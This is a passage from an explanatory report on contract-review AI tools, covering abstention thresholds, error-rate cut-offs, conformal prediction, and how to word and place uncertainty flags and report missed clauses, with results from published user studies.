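
The test covered case law, and results could differ for contracts. The generative models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and most were cheaper versions of their developers' products. Identifying a missing holding is also a more clearly defined task than identifying a missing contract schedule, because the test gave the models a list of candidates and an explicit option to reject them all.

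The policy works only if the models make different mistakes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which decision models and language models acting as judges got the same items wrong. Models also made the same mistakes in the experiment with hidden contract terms, so the policy will probably help least with unusual terms.

A similar problem occurs with contracts. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested an older model that returns passages in answer to questions about 41 types of clause. The model returned at least one passage for 1,335 (45.4%) of the 2,938 questions for which the contract contained no relevant clause. When asked about minimum purchase commitments, it returned at least one passage for all 70 contracts that had none. Tekin set the cut-offs to find 90% of the relevant passages wherever possible, so the model returned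 text freely by design. Even so, it found only 82.2% of the relevant passages in the test contracts, and about four-fifths of what it returned matched nothing the lawyers had marked.

### Handing over only the likely errors

A firm would save the most time if software could identify the incorrect findings and send only those to a lawyer. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried this in a second study, using the same non-disclosure agreements. They gave other language models the agreement, the statement and the first model's answer, and asked whether an expert should take over. They trained two of these models on about 1,400 earlier answers and gave a third, GPT-4o, up to 30 examples.

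A trained version of GPT-3.5 did best, catching 30% of the first model's errors. GPT-4o caught 17.5% and Llama 2 caught 10%, and both did worse when shown which words had influenced the first model's answer. These percentages are imprecise because probably only about 40 of the 371 answers in the test were wrong. All three models are also old. The results still show that a model that can answer questions about contracts may not recognise another model's mistakes.

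The researchers then gave 43 people statements that the first model had got wrong and warned them that its answers were probably mistaken. The participants completed 73 reviews and scored 34.2 on F1. Several disagreed with the official answers. After one researcher revised 11 of 29 rechecked labels, the participants' F1 on those reviews rose from 34.9 to 79.4. The researcher changed a label only where the participant's reasoning was convincing, so the revision was very unlikely to lower their score. Even so, the result suggests that many of the supposed errors involved statements that careful readers could disagree about.

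If a firm counts a defensible reading as an error when it sets thresholds, it will lower the scores of good findings and send lawyers to correct them.

The researchers also estimated the effect of perfect handover, in which people review only the statements the model got wrong. The first model got 237 of 2,091 statements wrong. If people scored 34.2% on those, the combined score would be 0.887 × 100% + 0.113 × 34.2%, or 92.6%. At 212 seconds per statement, the reviews would take 14 hours, compared with 123 hours to review everything. The 92.6% is approximate because the calculation treats F1 as a percentage of correct answers.

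No system comes close to perfect handover. With the best model in the study, about 166 of the 237 errors would have reached the client unreviewed. A firm could gain the 14 hours only with better error detection, so no firm should budget on that figure now.

### Choose a cut-off that limits the error rate

Instead of estimating k, a firm can limit the share of findings it accepts that may be wrong, for example to 10%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes how to turn such a limit into a cut-off.

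The firm first collects findings that lawyers have already marked right or wrong, and lists some possible cut-offs before looking at the results. For each cut-off, it counts the findings that would pass and the errors among them. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, because a small sample might contain few errors by luck. It chooses the cut-off that passes the most findings while keeping the upper bound within the limit. If no cut-off qualifies, the firm concludes that the limit is unattainable.

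In the example of 100 findings, nine of the 60 top-scoring findings are wrong, an error rate of 15%. With 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 25%. The firm could not promise an error rate of 10% for any of these findings.

Stricter error limits require more data. Even if every accepted finding in the sample is correct, the firm needs 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than 10%, 59 for a limit of 5%, and 299 for 1%. For a liability cap with k = 180, the limit is 1/180, so the firm would need 538 accepted findings, all correct. These numbers apply to a single cut-off, and comparing several requires more findings.

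In Dong and Shinnou's tests on general-knowledge questions, stricter error limits also meant fewer answers. One small model was wrong on 23.9% of questions when it answered all of them. It could answer 91% of questions under a limit of 20% and 62% under a limit of 10%. Under a limit of 5%, the procedure failed to find a cut-off in 34 of 100 trials, and in the rest the model answered 18% of questions.

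Conformal prediction, the better-known version of this approach, returns a set of possible answers. The firm takes the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers on past questions and finds a level that, say, 90% of them reach. For a new question, the tool keeps every answer whose probability reaches that level. If the level is 0.30 and the model gives 0.60 to the date of the event and 0.35 to the date of the notice, both dates stay in the set. The tool can answer when one option remains and flag or abstain when several do.

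The guarantee is that about 90% of the sets will contain the correct answer, not that 90% of the tool's single answers will be right. Suppose the tool gives two possible answers to 50 of 100 questions, and one of the two is always correct. It gives a single answer to each of the other 50, and ten of those are wrong. Then 90 of the 100 sets contain the correct answer, but 20% of the single answers are wrong. A buyer should ask which of these rates a vendor is promising to control.

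### How unfamiliar contracts break the guarantee

Both methods assume that new findings come from the same mix as the ones used to set the cut-off, which statisticians call exchangeability. An unfamiliar supplier template, a reworded question or a new version of the model can violate this assumption.

Saeed and colleagues tested how well cut-offs set on familiar data work when the data changes, using small language models and short texts instead of contracts. They tried nine kinds of change, including new subjects and altered lists of options, with three training runs for each. With a limit of 10%, conformal prediction exceeded the limit in 14 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 9 of 27 for the larger one. A score trained to predict errors, combined with an upper bound like Dong and Shinnou's, exceeded it in five tests for the smaller model and three for the larger. This was partly because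 it answered fewer of the changed questions, 38% for the smaller model and 56% for the larger, compared with 54% and 74% under conformal prediction.

The smaller model would have been unreliable on some of the new subjects at any confidence cut-off. Even among the 5% of its decisions with the highest confidence, 30% to 60% were wrong. When the researchers removed the correct option, so that every remaining answer was wrong, their full system abstained only about 40% of the time.

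The same study also tested ways to detect when the data had changed. Watching for shifts in how often the model gave each answer caught 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of correct answers, but those changes did not reduce accuracy in its tests. Giving unfamiliar inputs a stricter cut-off made little difference. A firm is probably better off simply flagging every important finding on a new template until lawyers have checked a sample.

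Rare clauses cause trouble even when the template is familiar. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, tested a similar method on 1,000 human-rights cases, in about 90% of which the court had found a violation. With a 95% accuracy target, the system decided 14% of cases without review and was right on 96.8% of them, but that figure came mostly from the common outcome. When Saka repeated the test with different divisions of the data, errors on the rare "no violation" cases exceeded the limit 46% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the common ones.

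Contract collections are often too small to solve this. In Tekin's 102 test contracts, only nine of the 41 clause types appeared in at least 30 contracts and were absent from at least 30. The model never returned a false passage for governing law, but only 19 contracts lacked such a clause, so the true rate of false passages could still be nearly 17%. The contracts used to set the cut-offs contained no examples of source-code escrow, so the software returned nothing for that clause on any test contract and missed all five passages in the one contract that had them. If a tool has no tested cut-off for a clause type, it should tell the lawyer that it is abstaining for that reason.

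### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The tool may not be worth using if it requires all this reviewing. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any time a lawyer saves with generative AI creates a matching need to check its output, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj reasons that models cannot tell whether a statement is true and users cannot see how models reach an answer, so lawyers, who must stand behind everything they produce, have to check all of it. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and applies it to document review as well as to research and drafting.

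The example of 100 findings partly supports this. At k = 10, the recalibrated scores do not justify accepting any finding without review, so the lawyer can't save time by skipping checks. The tool can still save time if checking a finding is quicker than producing one. Suppose a lawyer needs four minutes to find and read each term unaided, but one minute to check a finding against a quoted clause. Reviewing all 100 findings would then take 100 minutes instead of 400. The saving disappears if the quotation doesn't settle the question and the lawyer has to read the surrounding sections anyway.

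The experiments had mixed results. Law students with the court tool worked faster and made fewer mistakes, even though they reviewed every recommendation. This is direct evidence that checking does not always cancel the gain. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested a model that gave no quotations and found that its answers did not let people work faster without losing accuracy.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj offers no measurements of time and devotes only about a paragraph to transactional lawyers. It adds that lawyers already check junior colleagues' work, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. The reply gives no measurements either. A commenter answered that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that does not exist, and that checking must also cover what the AI left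 out.

Invented material is less of a burden in contract review, because software can check every quotation against the uploaded document. Omissions are a serious burden, because a lawyer who must be certain that the tool missed nothing has to read the whole agreement. In that case, Yuvaraj's argument largely holds.

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less checking where earlier testing justifies it. Williams explains that this judgment needs evidence of how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. In the cost rule, these are 1 − p, k, and the share of errors that reviewers catch. Published studies of legal tools mostly measure how often the tools fail. Until a firm has tested the other two on its own work, it should assume that the savings will come from faster checks, not fewer checks.

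### Decisions for the supply agreement

For each question, the tool should first check whether it has the necessary documents, and abstain if it does not. It should then check whether the answer depends on a preference or a point of law that the reviewing lawyer cannot settle, and escalate if so. If the words conflict or have two reasonable readings, it should flag them. It should use the confidence score only for the remaining findings, with a threshold that reflects the value of the clause.

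| Question | Situation | Response | What would change the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's law governs? | One clear clause, and a score above the threshold | Answer, with the clause quoted | Another document names a different law: flag the conflict |
| Does the cap refer to fees paid or fees payable? | Clear words, but a misreading would be expensive | Flag the line for the lawyer to read, whatever the score | A very large tested sample of similar clauses with almost no errors: answer |
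| Does the date of the event or the notice fix the cap? | Two reasonable readings, worth £1.2 million and £0.3 million | Flag both; escalate to a specialist in the governing law if the client could face a claim above £0.3 million | Another document defines "claim": answer from the definition |
| Which obligation does the exception for Section 9 cover? | The number and the surrounding words point to different sections | Flag, and ask for the earlier draft | The parties correct the number: answer |
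| Do the terms in Schedule 4 meet the playbook? | The schedule is missing | Abstain, and ask for the file | The lawyer uploads it: run the check again |
| Is the data-loss term acceptable? | The playbook has no position | Escalate to the partner responsible for the playbook | The partner adds a position: compare the term with it |

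## Word and place the flag so that the reviewer checks the right thing

Suppose the tool correctly flags the liability cap in the supply agreement. The flag might be an amber dot, the words "medium confidence" or a sentence about the meaning of "claim", and only some of these would lead the lawyer to the problem. Researchers have compared many such signals, but mostly on medical questions, puzzles and general-knowledge text rather than contracts.

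### Hedged answers

A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that weakens a statement. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other saw impersonal ones ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

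| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with unhedged answers. That does not prove that "I'm not sure" works better than "there is uncertainty", because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. However, within the impersonal group, people agreed with hedged answers significantly less often than with unhedged ones (70.9% against 84.7%). The gap in the first-person group was smaller and could have been chance.

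The researchers placed the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right. Participants in the first-person group did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%), so the hedges seem to have made people more careful with everything the system told them. This helped because the system was wrong half the time. If a contract tool is right on nine findings in ten, the same general caution would mostly make lawyers recheck correct findings. It might also discourage them from using the tool, since participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

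A flag should make clear whether the contract is ambiguous or the tool may have misread it. Instead of "it's unclear", it should read either "this clause has two reasonable readings" or "the tool may have misread this line".

### Hedges on the right findings

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much depends on which answers carry a hedge. In their task, a person tells an AI model which puzzle piece to place, and the model picks one without the person seeing the board. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Five groups saw the same moves with different information:

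| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges only on moves known to be wrong | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was most uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

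People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably, even though it expressed no doubt. For a contract tool, this suggests that "the cap equals fees paid in the twelve months before the claim" is safer than "liability is capped at a year's fees", because the lawyer can compare the exact statement with the clause.

The hedges worked best when the researchers used the correct answers to place them, which no tool can do on a new contract. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69%) were wrong, only slightly above the error rate for all moves. People accepted slightly fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but also many fewer right ones, and neither change was statistically significant. Acceptance of right moves that carried a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of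 wrong moves that the model failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance.

Participants judged recordings and faced no consequences from the results, and the model, GPT-4.1, is old. Still, the comparison strongly supports measuring how well confidence scores separate right findings from wrong ones before designing the display. If the scores barely separate them, better wording will only make lawyers trust a poor signal.

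### Numbers, words and colours

People do not agree on how much confidence a phrase expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked ten online workers per language to read hedged answers and give the lowest and highest confidence that each seemed to express. For English, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide. A firm may require a score of 0.80 to accept an address for notices and 0.98 to accept a renewal deadline. Those thresholds are only 18 points apart, which is less than the range one reader may attach to one phrase, so a lawyer who reads "probably correct" cannot tell which threshold the finding has passed.

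Readers and models can also interpret the same words differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. For each phrase, they then calculated the value that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right.

| Phrase | Human readers | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
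|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The last column shows how often GPT-4o's answers containing each phrase were correct on one set of questions, not the probability GPT-4o uses the phrase to express. The zero for "likely" probably comes from a handful of examples, and the values could be quite different on contracts. But a reader who took "very likely" in its ordinary sense would have trusted those answers far too much.

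A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, so that a firm could learn to interpret them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this across 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence from how many of the model's repeated answers contradicted that sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences that used a given hedge.

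Within one set of questions, a hedge's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11, but it rose to 0.26 when the averages were applied to a different set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all had nearly the same average confidence, so the choice of phrase conveyed little. Most models ranked hedged and unhedged sentences consistently, but in most models the ranking of the hedges alone was much less stable. A lawyer might therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from the choice between "likely" and "probably".

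Strongly worded answers can also be wrong. In Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou's *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of GPT-4o's most confidently worded answers were wrong (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). The paper also cites research in which people relied even more on plain answers, with no expression of confidence, than on strongly worded ones. So to a lawyer, a finding without a flag looks settled rather than neutral.

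A firm that translates its flags should test them again in the new language, because readers may interpret them differently. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese readers gave lower values to confident phrases than readers of the other six languages did. Rathi and colleagues tested bilingual people and found that the same person was more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation.

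A developer can avoid much of this by not letting the model choose its own hedges. The software can use the recalibrated confidence score to select one of a few fixed phrases, each with its observed record, such as "about 85 in 100 similar findings were correct". The figure has to come from marked contracts, because a percentage that the model writes itself is even less reliable than its hedges. Terranova and colleagues compared four ways to obtain a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, including its hedges, and found that its stated numbers were the worst calibrated.

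Colour has the same weakness as a vague phrase. It can also leave lawyers unsure what is being flagged, since red might mean either that the client should reject the term or that the tool may have misread it. A lawyer who mistakes a possible misreading for a bad term could spend an hour negotiating a clause that the contract doesn't contain. Colours should therefore show only one of these, with a written label beside them, which also helps readers who cannot tell red from green.

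### Marks on words, findings and whole answers

A tool can mark single words, steps of an analysis or a whole answer as uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared all three with a version that showed no uncertainty. They randomly assigned 192 people to four groups of 48 and gave each person eight hard medical questions. Every group saw the same AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow the links in the answers or search the web.

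The first group with marks saw a red background behind words that the model had generated with low probability. The second saw a diagram of the main claim, with the arguments for and against it and an uncertainty figure for each. The third saw a red bar showing a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
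| Marks on words | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| One figure for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Marking words made people agree with the AI more, and the increase was statistically significant. They agreed more often both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, possibly because a few red words make the unmarked ones look verified. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to meaning, as the earlier example of "months" after "twelve" showed. In the liability cap clause, a tool might highlight "preceding" because "previous" was equally likely, and leave "claim" unmarked.

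By contrast, people who saw the diagram checked outside sources less often than the group without marks. They followed links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without outside sources, but they were no more accurate. A detailed display of the model's reasoning can replace the check it was meant to prompt. A lawyer could make the same mistake by studying the tool's analysis of the cap without opening the contract.

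None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. This may be because the uncertainty figures were poor, the questions were very hard, or both. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the figures' quality.

The results so far do not favour any particular amount of detail, but detail about the thing to check seems to help. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a display that marks doubtful details in a long AI answer, ranks them, and opens a card explaining how each one might be wrong and how to check it. For a statement that someone worked in a law firm in San Francisco, the card might separate the city from the type of employer, because either could be wrong.

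In one comparison, 18 people aged 18 to 26 used both U-Lens and a display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They used the two on different texts and had to choose five points to check in each text.

| Result | Labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Minutes per check | 3.52 | 2.65 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
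| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the improvement in correct judgments was not. Participants also wrote better notes for the person who would take over the text, which matters when an associate passes a contract to a partner. One participant explained the weakness of the labels: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?"

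U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, including finer marks, a ranked list, explanations and suggested checks, so the experiment cannot show which of these saved the time. Participants used the system's first suggestion for how to check a point in only 43 of 90 cases, so they did not simply obey it.

Six of the 18 participants worried that the marks interrupted their reading or distracted them from the rest of the text, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. This worry is reasonable, since readers in the mammography experiment described earlier missed more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. Eight participants found the cards too long or repetitive. A contract tool could show one or two lines beside the finding and the rest when the reviewer clicks.

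### The source beside the finding

A lawyer can check a finding most directly against the contract. In the puzzle experiment, people who could see the board accepted the fewest wrong moves, even though the model's message contained no hedge or extra description. But they also rejected more right moves than people who saw only the message.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested PaperTrail, a more elaborate display of sources, with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written texts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary display that linked sentences in the AI's answers to passages in four research papers. PaperTrail split the answers and the papers into separate claims, matched them, and showed which claims had no support.

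| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the AI's text left unchanged, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the AI less but kept about as much of its text (the difference was not statistically significant). The researchers suggest that participants had doubts but lacked the time and energy to act on them. But people also leave a sentence unchanged when they check it and find it correct, so the amount of text kept can't distinguish careful from careless acceptance.

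Buyers should be wary of surveys in which lawyers report that a display made them more cautious, because a cautious lawyer can still sign off the same wrong figure. The display must also make the next step easy, for example by opening the contract at the line on the cap with the word "claim" highlighted. The court tool that helped law students had links like this, although the trial did not test them separately.

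### Disclaimers on the whole report

The easiest signal to add is a standard sentence at the top or bottom of every report, such as "AI can make mistakes". But it gives the lawyer no reason to check the liability cap before the governing law.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short advisory texts on finance, health and AI, with different disclaimers or none, and collected 378 sets of ratings. Readers rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer, 3.23 for a small one at the end, 3.40 for a bold one at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top. The differences were not statistically significant.

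This is weak evidence. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 on average, so the question did not measure what it was supposed to. The study also recorded opinions rather than decisions. Some participants wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and therefore more reliable, which would be an unwanted side effect, but these free-text comments can't show how common this reaction is.

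Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a more favourable result, from an experiment in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. A firm may in any case want a disclaimer to remind lawyers of their duties. But it should not count as a flag, because it appears equally on right and wrong findings and so doesn't help lawyers tell them apart.

### Asking for the lawyer's reading first

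The tool can also delay its answer. Before showing the cap, it could display the clause with the question "When does a claim arise?" Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Other versions make the user wait for the AI's answer or request it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these three versions with 199 people. Taken together, participants with forcing steps relied less on wrong AI suggestions than those who saw the suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The steps helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not. In the studies that Martin-Boyle and colleagues review, withholding a direct answer also reduced over-reliance, but it often took more time and did not reliably help people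 decide when to trust the AI.

Asking lawyers to write down their own answer before they see the tool's might work better than a delay alone, because any disagreement would then be visible. In the experiment on non-disclosure agreements, participants had to wait before seeing the model's answer but did not have to commit to their own, and they still missed most of the model's errors. The experiment did not test whether writing down an answer first would help.

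Suppose again that a lawyer needs four minutes to find and interpret a term unaided and one minute to check a finding. Checking 30 findings takes 30 minutes. If the lawyer must first form an independent view on all of them, the review takes 150 minutes, which is longer than the 120 it would take without the tool. If the lawyer does this for only the three most valuable clauses, the review takes 42 minutes.

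A forcing step, which makes the reviewer answer before seeing the tool's finding, makes sense for the liability cap but not for the address for notices. It is more useful when the tool gives a single answer on a clause where a mistake could be expensive than when a flag already sets out two readings, because then the reviewer has no single answer to copy. For the line on fees, a supervising lawyer could ask the associate to type the operative word, "paid" or "payable", before the tool's finding appears.

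### How many flags a lawyer can handle

People who receive too many warnings, most of them unimportant, start to ignore them all. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is a familiar problem in hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those alerts deserved to be overridden, and overriding them teaches doctors to dismiss later ones.

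A firm can estimate how many flags a lawyer can check by dividing the time available by the time each check takes. Suppose a lawyer has 20 minutes for the flags on one contract. The lawyer can finish seven checks at the 2.65 minutes per check measured with U-Lens, but only five at the 3.52 minutes measured with the vaguer labels.

Now suppose that three of the tool's 30 findings are wrong. With a strict setting, the tool flags seven findings, including two of the errors. With a looser setting, it flags 15, including all three. If the lawyer picks flags at random until the time runs out, the expected number of errors checked is:

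| | 7 flags, 2 of them on errors | 15 flags, 3 of them on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Specific flags: time for 7 checks | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Vague labels: time for 5 checks | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The looser setting flags more errors, but the lawyer finds fewer of them, even before fatigue sets in. A lawyer who has dismissed ten trivial flags will probably spend less than 2.65 minutes on the eleventh. Ranking the flags by expected loss would help in both settings.

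These times come from young adults checking facts about people, events and science, often on Wikipedia. A lawyer can confirm a governing-law clause in seconds but might need half an hour to investigate the meaning of "claim". The firm should time its own lawyers and set the limit based on the results. It should also consider the whole day's work, because seven flags on each of ten contracts would take just over three hours to check.

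If the lawyer doesn't have time to check every finding that exceeds the firm's flagging threshold, the tool should not silently drop the rest. The firm can allow more time, send some findings to a second reviewer, or group flags that one action would resolve. For example, if five findings depend on Schedule 4, the tool can show one request for the file instead of five warnings.

### What a vendor recommends

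Microsoft, which sells a legal version of Copilot with contract review, publishes general advice for designers of AI products. Its *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, and recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that…" and "I am not entirely certain that…". It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with the people who will use the system.

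This is a vendor's statement about good design, not a description of what its contract tool displays. The warning is sound, but the sample phrases would not be enough for the supply agreement, because the lawyer would still see only one figure for the cap.

A buyer can judge a product's display by uploading a contract with known problems and looking at what appears beside each one. If the display shows a percentage, the vendor should explain whether the model generated it or it comes from marked contracts. If the display uses colours, the buyer should find out whether they show risk to the client or doubt about the finding. The most revealing test is whether a lawyer who has not read the contract can tell what to do next from the flag alone.

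### A weak and a strong flag for the liability cap

A weak flag might look like this:

> **Liability cap: £1.2 million.** Medium confidence. This clause may be ambiguous. Please review carefully.

The lawyer would probably reread the clause, see a familiar formula and accept the figure. The flag shows one answer in bold and doesn't indicate that there is another. "Medium confidence" suggests that the tool may have misread the clause, although it has read the words correctly.

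A strong flag gives the lawyer something definite to settle:

> **Liability cap: £1.2 million or £0.3 million, depending on when a claim arises.**
>
> The agreement limits liability to "the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim" [link to the clause]. The uploaded documents do not define "claim".
>
> - If a claim arises when the event causes the loss, the cap is £1.2 million.
> - If a claim arises when the injured party sends notice, the cap is £0.3 million.
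>
> **What would settle it:** a definition in Schedule 4, which is missing from the upload, or court decisions on similar wording under the governing law.
>
> **Who should decide:** the reviewing lawyer, after asking the person who negotiated the clause whether the wording was deliberate. If the client could face a claim above £0.3 million, send the question to a specialist in the governing law.
>
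> *Visible to the client's side only. The tool has not changed the clause.*

The heading gives both amounts, so a lawyer who reads only the heading will not copy just one of them into the advice. The quotation lets the lawyer check the tool's reading, and the two results show why the point deserves the lawyer's time. The flag omits a confidence score because one would not help the lawyer choose between the readings.

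The same pattern, with small changes, works for other kinds of doubt. For the line on fees, the flag could read, "The tool read 'paid', not 'payable'. Check this word in the clause, because late payments would change the cap." A reviewer can resolve that in a few seconds without a specialist.

Researchers have tested some parts of this template, but not the whole of it and not on contracts:

| Part of the flag | Evidence |
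|---|---|
| An exact statement of the finding | Tested alone. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues |
| The precise words in doubt | Tested by Mei and colleagues, but only together with other features |
| How the finding could be wrong | Tested in the same combination |
| What to check | Tested in the same combination |
| A link to the clause | Indirect support from the puzzle experiment and the trial with court files |
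| Two legal readings with an amount for each | Inference: people can dispute a clause that looks clear to each of them |
| The person who should decide | Inference: different kinds of doubt need different people |
| No confidence score | Inference: a score does not show the reason for the doubt |

The amounts are the most promising of the untested parts, but also the easiest to get wrong. The tool has to find the fees for two different periods. If it doesn't have the invoices, it should give the two formulas and ask for the missing figures. A made-up £0.3 million would be more dangerous than "medium confidence", because its precision would make the lawyer less likely to check it.

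## Report what was not found and what was not read

A tool can only flag something it has found. If it overlooks the liability cap in the supply agreement, no flag will appear there, and a lawyer who reads only the flagged passages will miss the clause. The lawyer can check a reported cap by reading one line, but has to read the whole contract to confirm that there isn't one.

In the recent study *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, medical readers searching video of the bowel for lesions rarely looked beyond an AI system's marks. They missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with the marks and 211 without them. When they had the marks, they recorded no lesion the AI had missed, but this did little harm because the AI marked nearly every lesion.

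It is less clear that people overlook omissions more often than wrong statements. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding and 76% of those where it reported a false one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions in clinical notes about as often as other errors. However, the ultrasound result may not apply to contract review, because the lawyer has 40 pages to search rather than one image.

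A clause can also be truly absent, and its absence may be the most important fact about a contract. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) cites a casino's building contract that lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to $14.5 million in liability, more than twenty times the contract fee.

### What "not found" can mean

If a tool shows the same blank cell for every missing answer, the lawyer cannot tell which of these statements it stands for:

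| Statement | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The contract has no audit clause | No contract document deals with audits | Someone has read every document with this question in mind |
| The tool found no audit clause | The tool searched the text it had and returned nothing | A log of the question and the pages searched |
| The tool did not look for an audit clause | Nobody asked the question, or the text was unavailable | A list of unasked questions and unread pages |

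A tool should normally make only the second and third statements and leave the first to the lawyer. For example, the model that Tekin tested had no cut-off for source-code escrow, so its blanks for all 102 contracts meant "did not look", although they would have appeared to be the results of 102 searches.

Models can also give a substantive answer when the contract has no relevant clause. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested models on 58 scenarios for each of ten insurance contracts. When a contract had no clause governing the scenario, the models often answered that the insurer would deny the claim. Similarly, a tool that finds no term on assignment might report that the customer cannot assign the supply agreement, although the general law may allow it. The report should state that the tool found no term and treat the legal consequence as a separate question.

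### How often models miss a clause that is there

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, counting different settings of the same model separately. It gave each model 102 commercial contracts in full, with questions about 41 categories of clause. The model had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". The miss rate below is the share of questions with a relevant clause to which the model answered "no related clause".

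| Model | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 52.3 |
| GPT 4.1 | 7.1% | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 11.0% | 54.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 24.8% | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ (compressed), without reasoning | 30.6% | 47.5 |

The rate cannot be a share of all questions, because only about 30% of the questions had a relevant clause and the highest rate is 30.6%. The paper's definition could be read that way, however.

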